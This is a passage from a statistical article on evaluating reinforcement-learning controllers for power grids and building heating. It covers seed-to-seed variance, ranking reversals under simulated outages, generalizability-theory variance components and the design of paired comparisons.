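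The N-1 rule raised the mean score by 3.44 points, about as much as completing one more scenario out of 24. Over 30 seeds, that is convincing evidence of an improvement on these scenarios. But if a team had tested each controller only once, with independent seeds, the difference between the two scores would have a standard deviation of √(4.19² + 4.11²) = 5.87 points, so the true advantage would be only 0.59 standard deviations. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the worse controller would score higher about 28% of the time. The last column below shows the results of the same calculation for the other comparisons that Lehna and colleagues tested.

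| Comparison | Difference in means | p-value with 30 seeds | Chance of the wrong order with one seed each |
|---|---|---|---|
| N-1 against original rules | 3.44 | 0.0022 | 28% |
| N-1 and reversion against N-1 alone | 7.02 | 0.00000007 | 13% |
| N-1 and reversion against original rules | 10.46 | below 0.000000000001 | 5% |
| Learned controller against N-1 and reversion | 0.22 | 0.85 | 49% |

The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the two controllers had the same true mean. Even the 10-point (27%) improvement from both rules together would look like a decline in about one in 20 single-seed comparisons.

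Thirty seeds were not enough to show whether the learned controller or the best rules scored higher. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 2 points in favour of the rules to 2.5 in favour of the learned controller. Lehna and colleagues concluded that success depended largely on having the right set of actions, but they still preferred learning because the trained network chose actions faster.

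The comparison covers only one trained controller. The team tuned the settings with population-based training, which trains several networks side by side and passes on the settings of the better ones, but the paper reports no repeats of the whole training process. The standard deviation of 4.08 therefore doesn't include variation between training runs. It also leaves out the variation from choosing other weeks. Another run of the same method might have produced a controller that beat the rules or lost to them clearly.

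Scenarios from the weeks between November and March were harder for all controllers than those from summer weeks. The four scenarios that the learned controller completed with every seed were all in May or July. A test made up mainly of summer weeks would therefore have given higher scores and made the strongest controllers harder to tell apart.

The software version is also part of the test conditions. Binbinchen's original learned controller scored 52.42 in the competition, compared with 44.69 for the team's own rules. On a later version of Grid2Op, the controller did poorly with all 30 seeds, and Lehna and colleagues left it out of their comparison.

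These scores are now historical. Lehna and colleagues noted that a controller based on AlphaZero, which searches through possible sequences of actions, had already won the 2022 competition. But the size of the seed effect is still informative for tests with a similar opponent and number of scenarios.

### When an opponent reverses the ranking

Adding unplanned outages to a test can change what it measures and reverse the ranking of controllers. On their 14-substation grid, van der Sar and colleagues compared PPO controllers on held-out scenarios with and without an opponent that causes such outages. When the opponent was absent, controllers trained without it survived 87.3% of steps, compared with 57.9% for controllers trained with it. When the opponent was present, the figures were 4.7% and 5.7%, respectively.

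Two of their design experiments show larger changes in rank. One varied the network's inputs. The baseline network receives power flows, line loads, overload durations and the grid's layout, while a reduced version receives only the line loads. Without an opponent, the reduced version was the best of six, completing 92.8% of episodes compared with 78.6% for the baseline. With an opponent, no controller completed an episode, and the reduced version survived the smallest share of steps, 4.18% compared with 4.69% for the baseline.

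The other experiment limited the list of actions. Van der Sar and colleagues tested lists of 178, 133, 73 and 9 actions. They used PPO and a greedy controller, which does no learning. The greedy controller simulates every action on the list and takes the one that results in the lowest line load. Each cell in the table gives the survival rate without an opponent, then with one.

| Available actions | Greedy | PPO trained without an opponent | PPO trained with an opponent |
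|---|---|---|---|
| 178 | 100.0%, 9.55% | 85.7%, 4.74% | 61.7%, 6.22% |
| 133 (baseline) | 100.0%, 9.03% | 87.3%, 4.69% | 57.9%, 5.74% |
| 73 | 99.7%, 9.33% | 77.9%, 4.48% | 43.4%, 6.66% |
| 9 | 52.1%, 9.94% | 56.2%, 5.38% | 41.9%, 6.90% |

In every column, the nine-action list ranks last without an opponent and first with one. Van der Sar and colleagues attribute this to the experts' emphasis on robustness to line failures when they chose the nine actions.

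The PPO results are averages over five training seeds, and the tables don't report how much the seeds varied, so these reversals could be noise. Another of their experiments allows a rough check. They trained controllers with six reward functions and found that the choice had minimal effect on final performance. If the reward function had no effect, the six averages would differ only by chance, and their spread would show how noisy a five-run average is.

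For controllers trained and tested without an opponent, the six completion rates range from 71.6 to 81.0%, with a standard deviation of 3.3 points. When the same controllers face an opponent, their survival rates range from 4.34 to 4.93%, with a standard deviation of 0.21 points. The difference between two such averages would have a standard deviation √2 times as large, or about 4.7 points without an opponent and 0.30 points with one.

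By this measure, in tests without an opponent, the 14.2-point advantage of seeing only line loads is three times the noise and probably real for the settings used. In tests with an opponent, the 0.51-point deficit is only 1.7 times the noise, which is unremarkable for the lowest of six results. Among controllers trained with an opponent, the version that saw only line loads also ranked first in tests without an opponent and last in tests with one. This repeated pattern makes chance a less likely explanation, but that version was last by only 0.04 points.

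The advantage without an opponent also depends on the training settings, which can reverse the ranking even when the scenarios stay the same. In an appendix, van der Sar and colleagues report training controllers without an opponent but with the settings they had otherwise used for training with one. The version that saw only line loads completed 66.2% of episodes, below the baseline's 70.8%.

The evidence for the nine-action reversal is stronger. It appears in the greedy controller, which has no training seed, so random variation in training can't fully explain it. Among the PPO controllers trained with an opponent, the nine-action version beat the baseline by 1.16 points in the test with an opponent, about four times the noise estimated in the same way. But it led the 73-action version by only 0.25 points, so the nine-action list may not be the best one for a grid under attack. The greedy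 results could also change with new evaluation seeds.

All the scores with an opponent also reflect only the first week of each scenario, because the grid never survived into the second. Each scenario lasts about 8,000 steps, or four weeks, so a survival rate of 5% means the grid collapsed after about a day and a half. The 0.51-point gap between the baseline and the line-load version corresponds to about three and a half hours of simulated time. With a weaker opponent, more of each scenario would have counted towards the score, and the ranking might have changed again.

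### Unseen weather in building control

Weather plays a similar role in buildings to demand and outages on a grid. Unlike the outages from Grid2Op's opponent, the weather doesn't depend on a controller's actions, so a tester can give every controller exactly the same conditions.

Kasnesis and colleagues used this to compare controllers in a simulated three-storey office with 15 heated and cooled zones. They tested the controllers on the five noisy versions of a New York year and checked the temperature logs to confirm that the weather was the same for every controller. Their main controller uses active inference. It gives each zone a small planner that maintains a probability model of the zone and chooses the setting with the best expected comfort and energy use. The reinforcement-learning alternative was MADDPG, an algorithm that trains several controllers together. They also tested rule-based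 controllers, including a reactive rule that responds to current temperatures and a proactive one that heats or cools rooms in advance.

One score was the building's highest power demand during the year, which matters because many commercial tariffs charge for peaks. A single 15-minute value out of 35,040 determines this score, so it is an extreme case of a few steps deciding the result. The table shows the annual peak in kilowatts for four of the controllers. The version of MADDPG shown also received readings from electricity meters on each floor.

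| Controller | Original year | Five noisy years (mean ± standard deviation) | Hot climate | Cool climate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active inference | 84.7 | 88.3 ± 2.8 | 102.0 | 48.5 |
| MADDPG with floor meters | 91.9 | 97.0 ± 2.0 | 99.1 | 57.7 |
| Proactive rule | 92.4 | 90.9 ± 3.4 | 95.2 | 48.5 |
| Reactive rule | 93.2 | 93.8 ± 0.5 | 99.9 | 50.5 |

MADDPG had a lower peak than both rules on the original year, but the highest peak of the four controllers on the noisy years. It had also trained on the original year, for 50 simulated years, so part of its good result there may reflect familiarity with that year's weather. Some of the rest may be luck with a single peak. Kasnesis and colleagues trained each version of MADDPG only once, so luck in training may also have contributed.

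The clearest example of luck comes from the proactive rule, which involves no learning. The rule has a setting for how strongly it cools in summer. With one value of this setting, it happened to avoid the usual peak on the hottest day of the original year and reached only 82.8 kW, better than active inference. On the noisy years, the same value averaged 92.8 kW.

Active inference beat the reactive rule and the metered MADDPG in all five noisy years. Its average peak was 2.6 kW below the proactive rule's, but its peak was lower in only three of the five years, and Kasnesis and colleagues do not claim a robust advantage over that rule. They recommend testing on several noisy years and adding up the twelve monthly peaks, because these determine the bill and their sum doesn't depend on a single moment.

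Results from small perturbations of one year are also weak evidence of how controllers will perform in a different climate. In a hot Arizona year, active inference had the highest peak of the four controllers in the table and the lowest comfort score of all those tested. The cooling plant ran at full capacity for long periods, so active inference could reduce the peak only by sacrificing comfort.

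Training on more varied weather may make learned controllers more robust. *An experimental evaluation of Deep Reinforcement Learning algorithms for HVAC control* (Manjavacas, Campoy-Nieves and colleagues, 2024) reports that an earlier comparison found this effect in a simulated data centre after training with different weather models. It adds that the comparison covered only one building and that few studies of building control had examined robustness.

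### A field trial in two different winters

A tester cannot replay the weather in a real building. *Comparative Field Deployment of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control* (Mulayim, Pergantis and colleagues, 2025) reports tests of two controllers in the same occupied house in Indiana, each lasting about a month. Model predictive control (MPC), which uses a model of the house to plan ahead, ran in February and March 2023. The reinforcement-learning controller ran in January and February 2025 and kept learning, so the controller being measured changed during the trial. After removing incomplete days, the team had 23 days for each controller and, for comparison, 65 days of ordinary thermostat operation from the winter of 2022–23.

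A direct comparison of energy use would have rewarded whichever controller met milder weather. Mulayim and colleagues therefore fitted a straight line to the daily energy use *E* under each type of control,

E ≈ β(x − x<sub>0</sub>),

where *x* is a measure of temperature, β is the slope for that controller and x<sub>0</sub> is the same for all three. The estimated saving is 1 − β<sub>controller</sub>/β<sub>thermostat</sub>. The weather term cancels, provided that the straight line describes the house well and that nothing else important changed between the two winters.

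The ranking depended on which temperature measure was used as *x*. With the average outdoor temperature, reinforcement learning saved 20.9% and MPC 18.1%. With the difference between outdoor and indoor temperature, reinforcement learning saved 8.0% and MPC 11.3%. The indoor temperature averaged 18.3 °C under reinforcement learning, 19.1 °C under MPC and 19.9 °C under the ordinary thermostat, and the occupants reported discomfort three times during the reinforcement-learning trial. Savings calculated with the outdoor temperature include the effect of letting the house get colder. Using the temperature difference largely removes that effect and compares how efficiently the heating equipment ran.

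Neither gap was statistically significant (p = 0.80 and p = 0.25). With the outdoor measure, the 95% confidence interval for the difference in savings runs from 25 percentage points in favour of reinforcement learning to 20 in favour of MPC. These intervals may be too narrow, because the standard regression treats days as independent, while neighbouring days often fall in the same cold spell.

In the winter of 2022–23, Mulayim and colleagues alternated between MPC and the ordinary thermostat, so both were tested in weather from the same season. Including the reinforcement-learning controller in this rotation would have made the comparison depend less on the regression, though the heat stored in the house would have needed time to settle after each switch.

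## Separating training variation, scenario variation and evaluation noise

Most published scores mix training variation, scenario variation and evaluation noise. Lehna and colleagues varied the evaluation seed for a single trained controller, and van der Sar and colleagues varied the training seed on one fixed scenario set, so neither experiment can show which source matters more. To compare the sources, a tester can save several controllers from the same training method, run every controller on every scenario, and repeat each run with new evaluation seeds. Statisticians call this a crossed design. The repeats require more simulation time but no further training.

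### A score as a sum of effects

Let y<sub>smr</sub> be the score of the controller from training seed *s* on scenario *m* in repeat *r*. The crossed model splits this score into five terms:

y<sub>smr</sub> = μ + a<sub>s</sub> + b<sub>m</sub> + (ab)<sub>sm</sub> + e<sub>smr</sub>.

| Term | Name | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| μ | Overall mean | The method's average over all possible controllers and scenarios |
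| a<sub>s</sub> | Training-seed effect | How much better or worse this controller is than the method's average controller |
| b<sub>m</sub> | Scenario effect | How much easier or harder this scenario is for all controllers |
| (ab)<sub>sm</sub> | Seed-by-scenario effect | A strength or weakness of this controller on this scenario in particular |
| e<sub>smr</sub> | Evaluation noise | The luck of one repeat, such as the timing of outages |

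Suppose a method has a mean survival rate of 80%. One of its controllers is generally 5 points better than average, and one January week is 20 points harder than average. The controller should therefore average 65% on that week, but it averages 55% over many repeats because the week includes maintenance and the controller never learned to reconnect a line afterwards. The seed-by-scenario effect is −10 points. If a single repeat reaches 60%, its evaluation noise is +5 points.

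The model assumes that the four effects after μ are independent random draws with a mean of zero. The variance of each effect is a variance component, and the four components add up to the variance of a single episode's score.

This way of dividing up a score comes from generalizability theory, which Cronbach and colleagues introduced in 1963 for psychological and educational tests. A person's score depends partly on the version of the test, the occasion and the tester. Classical test theory combined these sources of variation into a single error term, whereas generalizability theory measures each one separately so that testers can improve the test's design (Shavelson and Webb, 1981, *Generalizability Theory*).

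### Estimating the components from saved controllers

Evaluation noise is the easiest component to isolate. If the same controller runs on the same scenario with several evaluation seeds, only the seed differs between runs, so any spread in the results is evaluation noise.

The other components need a correction. The average of three repeats still contains some noise, so the averages differ more than the true effects do. Analysis of variance (ANOVA) removes this excess. It computes a mean square for each source, which is a sum of squared differences divided by the number of independent differences in it. MS<sub>S</sub> comes from the controllers' averages, MS<sub>M</sub> from the scenarios' averages and MS<sub>E</sub> from the repeats. MS<sub>SM</sub> comes from the differences between controller–scenario pairs that the controller and scenario averages leave unexplained. With *S* training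 seeds, *M* scenarios and *R* repeats, the estimates are:

- σ²<sub>noise</sub> = MS<sub>E</sub>
- σ²<sub>seed×scenario</sub> = (MS<sub>SM</sub> − MS<sub>E</sub>) / R
- σ²<sub>seed</sub> = (MS<sub>S</sub> − MS<sub>SM</sub>) / (MR)
- σ²<sub>scenario</sub> = (MS<sub>M</sub> − MS<sub>SM</sub>) / (SR)

In an invented example, the survival rates of a method's controllers have standard deviations of 0.08 from training seeds, 0.20 from scenarios, 0.12 from the seed-by-scenario effect and 0.10 from evaluation noise. A tester runs five controllers on 24 scenarios three times each, 360 episodes in all. If the mean squares take their expected values, the calculation recovers the components exactly:

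| Source | Mean square | Calculation | Variance component |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation noise | 0.0100 | 0.0100 | 0.0100 |
| Seed by scenario | 0.0532 | (0.0532 − 0.0100) / 3 | 0.0144 |
| Training seed | 0.5140 | (0.5140 − 0.0532) / 72 | 0.0064 |
| Scenario | 0.6532 | (0.6532 − 0.0532) / 15 | 0.0400 |

In a real experiment, the mean squares would differ from these values by chance, and a variance estimate can even be negative. Testers usually replace a negative estimate with zero.

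A tester who runs each pair of seed and scenario only once can't separate the seed-by-scenario effect from evaluation noise. This doesn't affect the standard error of that experiment's average, but the tester can't tell whether repeats would be worth running.

Changing one source of variation at a time gives misleading shares of the variance. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) examines controllers trained with reward functions written by a language model. The experiment first combined one reward function with ten training seeds, then one training seed with ten reward functions. In several environments the two shares added up to more than 100%, because each included the interaction between seed and reward function. A fully crossed design in four environments avoided the problem. In the invented example, many controllers on one scenario would have a variance of 0.0308, and one controller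 on many scenarios would have a variance of 0.0644. These add up to 134% of the true total of 0.0708, because both include the seed-by-scenario effect and the noise.

### The standard error of an average score

Once the components are known, they predict the precision of any planned test. The variance of the average over n<sub>s</sub> seeds, n<sub>m</sub> scenarios and n<sub>r</sub> repeats is

Var(ȳ) = σ²<sub>seed</sub>/n<sub>s</sub> + σ²<sub>scenario</sub>/n<sub>m</sub> + σ²<sub>seed×scenario</sub>/(n<sub>s</sub>n<sub>m</sub>) + σ²<sub>noise</sub>/(n<sub>s</sub>n<sub>m</sub>n<sub>r</sub>),

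and the standard error is its square root. The formula divides each component by the number of independent draws from that source.

| Design in the invented example | Seed term | Scenario term | Interaction and noise | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 seeds, 24 scenarios, 1 repeat | 0.00128 | 0.00167 | 0.00020 | 0.056 |
| 5 seeds, 24 scenarios, 3 repeats | 0.00128 | 0.00167 | 0.00015 | 0.056 |
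| 10 seeds, 24 scenarios, 1 repeat | 0.00064 | 0.00167 | 0.00010 | 0.049 |
| 5 seeds, 48 scenarios, 1 repeat | 0.00128 | 0.00083 | 0.00010 | 0.047 |

Tripling the repeats barely reduces the standard error here. Doubling the scenarios helps slightly more than doubling the seeds, and it usually takes less compute because it needs no training. If one training run takes as much compute as 100 test episodes, the original design takes the equivalent of 620 episodes, the design with 48 scenarios takes 740 and the design with ten seeds takes 1,240. Adding only seeds or only scenarios has a limited effect. With 24 scenarios the standard error can't fall below 0.041, even with unlimited seeds, and with five seeds it can't fall below 0.036, even with unlimited scenarios.

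A tester who treats the 120 episodes of the first design as independent would divide the total variance, 0.0708, by 120, take the square root and report a standard error of 0.024, less than half the true value. A 95% confidence interval based on it would contain the method's true mean only about 60% of the time. Extra repeats make the underestimate worse. With ten repeats per pair, the tester would have 1,200 episodes and report a standard error of 0.008, while the true value would still be 0.055.

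The risk is greatest when simulation takes little compute. *PowerZooJax* compares methods on matched pairs of training seed and episode, with five seeds and 10 to 50 episodes per seed. That gives up to 250 pairs, but only five independently trained controllers per method.

The formula also gives a standard error for each of the four kinds of claim a score can support. For each kind, the tester keeps only the components that could change the answer.

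| Claim in the invented example (24 scenarios, 1 repeat) | Components that count | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| One controller, on these scenarios | Noise | 0.020 |
| One controller, in future operation | Scenario, interaction, noise | 0.052 |
| The method, on these scenarios (5 seeds) | Seed, interaction, noise | 0.039 |
| The method, in future operation (5 seeds) | All four | 0.056 |

The best use of a budget therefore depends on the claim. If the claim is about how the method performs on these 24 scenarios, five more seeds would cut the standard error from 0.039 to 0.027. Similarly, for tests of language models, NIST's *New Report* (2026), an announcement by the US standards agency, distinguishes accuracy on a benchmark's questions from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. It notes that two models may differ significantly on the first but not on the second.

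### Planning a test from a pilot

Generalizability theory separates these two steps into a generalizability study, which estimates the variance components, and a decision study, which uses them to choose a design. Shavelson and Webb illustrate this with 20 disaster survivors. Two interviewers questioned each survivor, and two raters then scored the interviews for anxiety. The variance between survivors was 1.84, and the survivor-by-interviewer component was 1.82 because the interviewers drew different information from different people. With one interviewer and one rater, real differences between survivors made up 33% of the variance relevant to ranking them. With two of each, the share was 56%. By the same formula, adding only a second interviewer would have raised the share from 33% to 48%, and adding only a second rater would have raised it to 40%.

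*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) recommends that testers of language models run a small pilot covering the factors that will vary in actual use. They can then compare designs that fit the same computing budget. Testers of controllers face a similar choice between more seeds, more scenarios and more repeats.

Shavelson and Webb also distinguish relative from absolute decisions. Choosing the better of two controllers is a relative decision. If both run on the same scenarios, a hard week lowers both scores, and the shared effect cancels in the difference. Checking whether a controller survives at least 90% of steps is an absolute decision, so the full effect of the chosen weeks' difficulty remains in the score.

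### Sixty training runs in a grid world

*Memory or a Clock?*, by Rodrigo Reveron-Fonseca, gives the most complete published example for reinforcement learning. In its grid-world task, an agent on a 7 × 7 map sees only the 5 × 5 squares in front of it and must pick up a red ball within 32 steps. A green key serves as a distraction. The maps are the scenarios.

Reveron-Fonseca compared an LSTM, a neural network that carries information from one step to the next, with an MLP, which uses only its current input. Each type was trained with the same 30 seeds, for 60 runs in total. At the end of training, each network ran on 64 test maps that it had not trained on. It then ran on all of them three more times with fixed weights and new evaluation seeds, which can change the results because the networks sample their actions from probabilities. The experiment took about six and a half hours on a laptop.

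The LSTM succeeded on 84.0% of the test maps and the MLP on 58.9%, a gap of 25.1 percentage points (95% confidence interval 20.8 to 29.5). Repeating the test barely changed the averages but did change the scores of individual networks. The correlation between networks' scores in two repeats was 0.81 across the 30 LSTM networks and 0.70 across the MLP networks.

For the MLP, the components of the variance in a single attempt were as follows:

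| Component | Variance | Share of one attempt | Contribution to a network's score on the 64 fixed maps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training seed | 0.0032 | 1% | 0.0032 |
| Map | 0.0911 | 37% | None, because all networks share the maps |
| Seed by map | 0.0184 | 8% | 0.0003 |
| Evaluation noise | 0.1313 | 54% | 0.0021 |

Training seeds explain hardly any of the variation between single attempts but most of the variation between the networks' average scores, because averaging over 64 maps divides the noise variance by 64 and leaves the seed effect unchanged. Noise still accounts for about 37% of the variation between MLP networks' scores, 16% for LSTM networks, and 25% for the gap between the two types when compared seed by seed.

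The results were very different for a pass/fail verdict on the same runs. A network passed, or "acquired" the task, if it reached at least 75% success in two consecutive tests on 32 validation maps during training, though the threshold could be higher for a network that started well. Twenty-six of the 30 LSTM networks passed and no MLP network did. But noise made up 76% of the variance in the LSTM verdicts, which is why new evaluation seeds changed eight of them. On 32 maps, one lucky or unlucky attempt changes the score by about 3 points, enough to move a network near the threshold across it. The 76% estimate is uncertain because the interval for the seed component of the verdict includes zero.

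The choice of measure therefore greatly affects how many training runs are needed. The table gives the number of paired seeds needed for a 95% interval of ±5 points around the difference between the two types on the fixed maps. The learning-curve measure averages success over all of training.

| Measure | One test per network | Three tests per network |
|---|---|---|
| Final success on test maps | 21 | 18 |
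| Average height of the learning curve | 5 | 4 |
| Pass/fail verdict | 181 | 90 |

The verdict benefits most from more tests because most of its variance is evaluation noise. The learning-curve measure needs the fewest seeds, but it combines learning speed with final performance, so it measures something different.

For a claim about new maps, the number of seeds required for final success rises from 21 to 178. Both types of network are tested on the same maps, but the LSTM's advantage is larger on some maps than on others, so a different set of 64 would give a different gap. The published figures imply that the choice of maps alone contributes about 4.7 of the allowed 5 points, which leaves little room for variation between seeds. By the same formula, testing on 128 maps would reduce the requirement to fewer than 35 seeds. For the MLP's own success rate, the 64 maps contribute more than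 5 points, so no number of seeds would be enough.

A precise estimate of a performance gap doesn't explain its cause. In a follow-up with 20 new seeds, Reveron-Fonseca gave an MLP the same size as the LSTM one extra input, the number of steps elapsed. On 64 new maps, the MLP came within 3.3 points of the LSTM, so most of the LSTM's apparent memory advantage came from information about elapsed time.

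### Why the shares change between experiments

These percentages describe one task, one algorithm and networks with at most about 11,000 weights. Another experiment would give different shares, partly because each share depends on what else the experimenter varied. In *Revisiting Critic Estimation in Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms* (2026), differences between continuous-control tasks made up about 75% of the variance for one group of methods and 24 to 45% for another. With only one task, this component would have been absent, and the shares of seeds and episodes would have been larger. According to the paper, a low seed share can also mean that a method always fails.

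That study divides up raw sums of squares without the subtractions that ANOVA estimators use. The share of variation it attributes to seeds therefore includes some episode noise, especially when each controller runs only a few episodes.

*Teach it to stop, not just to click* (2026), on agents that operate a computer, appears to contradict the evidence that training seeds matter, but it understates the total effect of retraining with a new seed. It crossed three independent sets of training data with eight training seeds, found that the seed effect made up at most 10% of the variance, and concluded that reseeding is never the main source of variation. The seed effect in this design measures only whether the same seed number does well with all three data sets. There is little reason to expect that, since runs that start from the same weights soon diverge when their data differ. Repeated tests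 of a fixed agent always gave the same result, so the unexplained differences between runs must also have arisen in training, and they should be counted as part of the effect of reseeding.

The experiment does show that the choice of training data is a source of variation, which the basic crossed model leaves out. Separating its effect from that of the training seed requires several training sets, each trained on with several seeds.

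### Too few controllers and scores that strain the model

Shavelson and Webb call the estimation of variance components the theory's Achilles heel. In the invented example with five controllers, 24 scenarios and three repeats, the formula they give puts the standard error of an estimated component at 9% of the true value for noise, 18% for the interaction, 32% for scenarios and 79% for training seeds. If the estimated standard deviation between controllers is 0.08, the true value could plausibly lie between about 0.04 and 0.24. With 30 controllers, the range would narrow to about 0.06 to 0.11.

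*CRAX* reports that using more than five seeds does little to narrow the interval for a mean score on most of its tasks, but estimating how much controllers differ requires more seeds.

Simulations in ecology show the same weakness. Gomes (2022), in *Should I use fixed effects or random effects*, generated 10,000 data sets for each of nine designs, with tree heights measured at three, five or ten forest sites. The model underestimated the variance between sites. With fewer sites, the error grew and estimates at or near zero became more common. The estimated effects of sunlight and predators on tree height were correct on average even with three sites, but this is of little help in comparing training methods. Sunlight varied within each site, whereas each controller is trained by only one method, so the uncertainty about a method's average depends directly on the variance between its controllers.

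There is no agreed minimum number of groups. Oberpriller, de Souza Leite and Pichler (2022), in *Fixed or random?*, found rules of thumb of five to eight groups in ecology, 10 to 20 in psychology and 30 to 50 in sociology, and described the thresholds as seemingly arbitrary. An interval around the estimate is more informative than any such rule. For example, *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) reports a generalizability analysis of five language models in which the coefficient, which can range from 0 to 1, was 0.25, with a 95% interval from 0 to 0.88.

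Success or failure on a single scenario is also hard to fit into the model, because the variance of a yes/no outcome depends on its success probability *p*. It is always p(1 − p). At the MLP's success rate of 58.7%, that is 0.242, close to the 0.244 total of the four components in the grid world. For a controller that succeeds 95% of the time, the total can't exceed 0.048. A team that plans tests of a strong later version with components from a weak early one would therefore get the wrong sample size.

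A generalized linear mixed model, which NIST recommends for language-model tests, handles this by adding the effects on a different scale:

ln[ p / (1 − p) ] = μ + a<sub>s</sub> + b<sub>m</sub> + (ab)<sub>sm</sub>.

On the log-odds scale, an effect of +1 raises a success probability of 50% to 73%, but raises 95% only to 98%, so predictions never exceed 100%. This scale requires further assumptions about how the effects combine. Survival rates have a similar problem, since many episodes may end at exactly 100% and the rest soon after the first serious outage.

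Testing too few controllers can also hide a split into two groups. With five seeds, a test in *Teach it to stop, not just to click* found no clear sign of two groups (p = 0.38). The second group became visible only with the tenth seed.

Resampling avoids some of these assumptions, including that effects are normally distributed. *The MultiBERTs* (2021) proposes the Multi-Bootstrap for language models trained several times with different seeds. Applied to controllers, it would resample both training seeds and scenarios, so the spread of the resampled averages would reflect both sources of variation. With only five seeds, however, ordinary resampling makes the seed part of the standard error about 11% too small, and a type of failure that none of the five controllers shows will never appear in the resamples.

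### When future scenarios differ from the sample

The scenario term in the formula describes random draws from the same population as future operation. Suppose that one type of storm occurs in 5% of future weeks and lowers a controller's survival rate from 80% to 30%, but the scenario generator never produces it. The test then overstates the future average by 2.5 percentage points. Adding scenarios from the same generator shrinks the reported standard error but does not correct this bias.

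Scenarios can also depend on each other. Four consecutive weeks from one cold winter contain less information than four weeks from different years, so the effective number of scenarios is smaller than the number tested. By contrast, if the selection is balanced, such as two weeks from every month, a formula that treats the 24 weeks as purely random overstates the error for an average year.

### The missing measurement for infrastructure

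No published study of power grids, buildings, traffic control or cyber-defence appears to include a crossed decomposition of this kind. Each existing experiment varies only some of the sources of variance, and the results can't simply be combined because the systems, scores and test conditions differ.

Computing time is one obstacle to separating these sources of variation. *PowerZooJax* cites a power-grid control benchmark whose baselines took roughly 120,000 processor hours to train and evaluate. In *Centrally Coordinated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Power Grid Topology Control* (2025), the most computationally demanding method finished training on only two of ten seeds on a 14-substation grid with an opponent. With two results, the 95% interval for the standard deviation between controllers runs from about 0.4 to 32 times the observed value, even if the results follow a normal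 distribution. Simulators that run entirely on graphics processors, as *PowerZooJax* does, should make larger experiments practical.

A grid experiment would also need to handle evaluation seeds more carefully. If every controller faces a scenario with the same opponent seed, they may all meet the same badly timed outage, and their noise is no longer independent. Training more controllers wouldn't average out this shared effect. The tester can add a term for each combination of scenario and evaluation seed, or give every controller its own evaluation seeds when estimating the variance components.

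Some teams may already have enough data for a first estimate. Anguiano-Batanero and colleagues tested five controllers from each method on the same 20 scenarios. The tests had no opponent or exploration, so one pass per scenario should be enough. The estimate could be calculated from a table of each controller's result on each scenario, though it would mostly describe conditions familiar from training.

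## Deciding whether one controller outperforms another

The standard errors of two controllers' scores are not enough to determine whether the scores differ by more than chance would produce. If both controllers ran on the same scenarios, part of the error is common to both scores and cancels in the difference. If they ran on different scenarios, both errors contribute fully to the difference.

### Testing on the same scenarios

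Suppose each controller runs once on *n* scenarios, and its score varies between scenarios with variance σ². With separate scenarios for each controller, the difference between the two averages has a variance of 2σ²/n. With shared scenarios, the tester can subtract one score from the other in each scenario and average the differences. The variance of this paired comparison is

Var(mean difference) = 2σ²(1 − ρ) / n,

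where ρ is the correlation between the two controllers' scores across scenarios. It is high when the weeks that are hard for one controller are also hard for the other.

In the invented example, a controller's survival rate has a variance of 0.0644 across scenarios, of which 0.0400 comes from difficulty that all controllers share. The correlation between two controllers' survival rates is therefore 0.0400/0.0644 = 0.62. The standard error of the difference between them is 0.073 with 24 separate scenarios per controller and 0.045 with 24 shared scenarios. Reaching 0.045 with separate scenarios would take about 63 per controller. The tester gets the smaller error only by calculating it from the 24 per-scenario differences. Combining the two controllers' standard errors gives 0.073 even when the scenarios are shared.

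Testing each method on its own set of scenarios is a bigger problem when the claim is about training methods, because training more controllers doesn't average out a difference in difficulty between the two sets. If each method has its own 24 scenarios, the standard error in the example can't fall below 0.058, however many controllers the team trains.

Evaluating both controllers on the same seeds can also remove some of the remaining noise. This helps less on a power grid, where the opponent's choice of which line to attack depends partly on the controller's earlier actions.

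### Sharing training seeds

The same formula applies if a team trains two methods with the same seeds and subtracts the scores seed by seed. Whether this helps depends on how strongly the two methods' scores are correlated across seeds.

Sharma (2025), in *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?*, compared two versions of a government that learns to set taxes for 100 households in a simulated economy. One version could also pay a universal basic income, but the two were otherwise identical, including the learning algorithm and its settings. Across 22 shared seeds, the six correlations between the two versions' results ranged from 0.68 to 0.99, and five were above 0.9. With equal variances and a correlation of 0.9, one pair of runs that share a seed estimates the difference between versions as precisely as ten independent pairs.

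Pairing the runs changed some of the conclusions. When the government's goal combined growth and equality, the basic income lowered the Gini index of wealth, a measure of inequality, by 0.039. The paired 95% interval for the change was −0.052 to −0.027. Treating the same runs as independent widened the interval to −0.097 to 0.018, which doesn't rule out an increase.

Two different algorithms given the same seed have much less in common. A seed only selects a stream of random numbers, and one algorithm may use the first draws to set up a single network while another uses them for three networks and its exploration. Sharma warns that pairing gains little if the algorithms use the seed to control different random processes. Even runs of a single algorithm may be almost uncorrelated, as were Bjorck and colleagues' pairs of robot controllers that shared a starting point. Sharma suggests that the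 simulated economy settles into one of a few tax regimes and that the seed largely determines which one. The seed also fixed the random events during testing, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the correlation arose in training.

With few seeds, pairing uncorrelated training runs gives a wider confidence interval than an independent comparison. Sharma describes the two as equivalent, which is true of their variance. Five pairs give five differences, so the multiplier for a 95% interval is 2.78, compared with 2.31 for two independent groups of five. The correlation has to exceed about 0.3 to make up for this, and a negative correlation widens the interval further. For different algorithms, the safer default is to treat training runs as unpaired and share only the scenarios. Pairing suits variants that differ in one component. *RLHarness* (2026), on models that reason about text and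 images, uses it this way, with ten matched runs per comparison that share their initial weights, data and training schedule.

### The part that does not cancel

Shared scenarios remove only the difficulty that affects both methods equally. The true gap between the methods can still vary from scenario to scenario. If τ² is the variance of that gap, the difference between two methods' averages has the variance

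2 [ σ²<sub>seed</sub>/n<sub>s</sub> + σ²<sub>seed×scenario</sub>/(n<sub>s</sub>n<sub>m</sub>) + σ²<sub>noise</sub>/(n<sub>s</sub>n<sub>m</sub>n<sub>r</sub>) ] + τ²/n<sub>m</sub>,

with n<sub>s</sub> training seeds per method, n<sub>m</sub> shared scenarios and n<sub>r</sub> repeats. A claim about the fixed scenario set doesn't need the last term, but a claim about future operation does, and only more scenarios reduce it.

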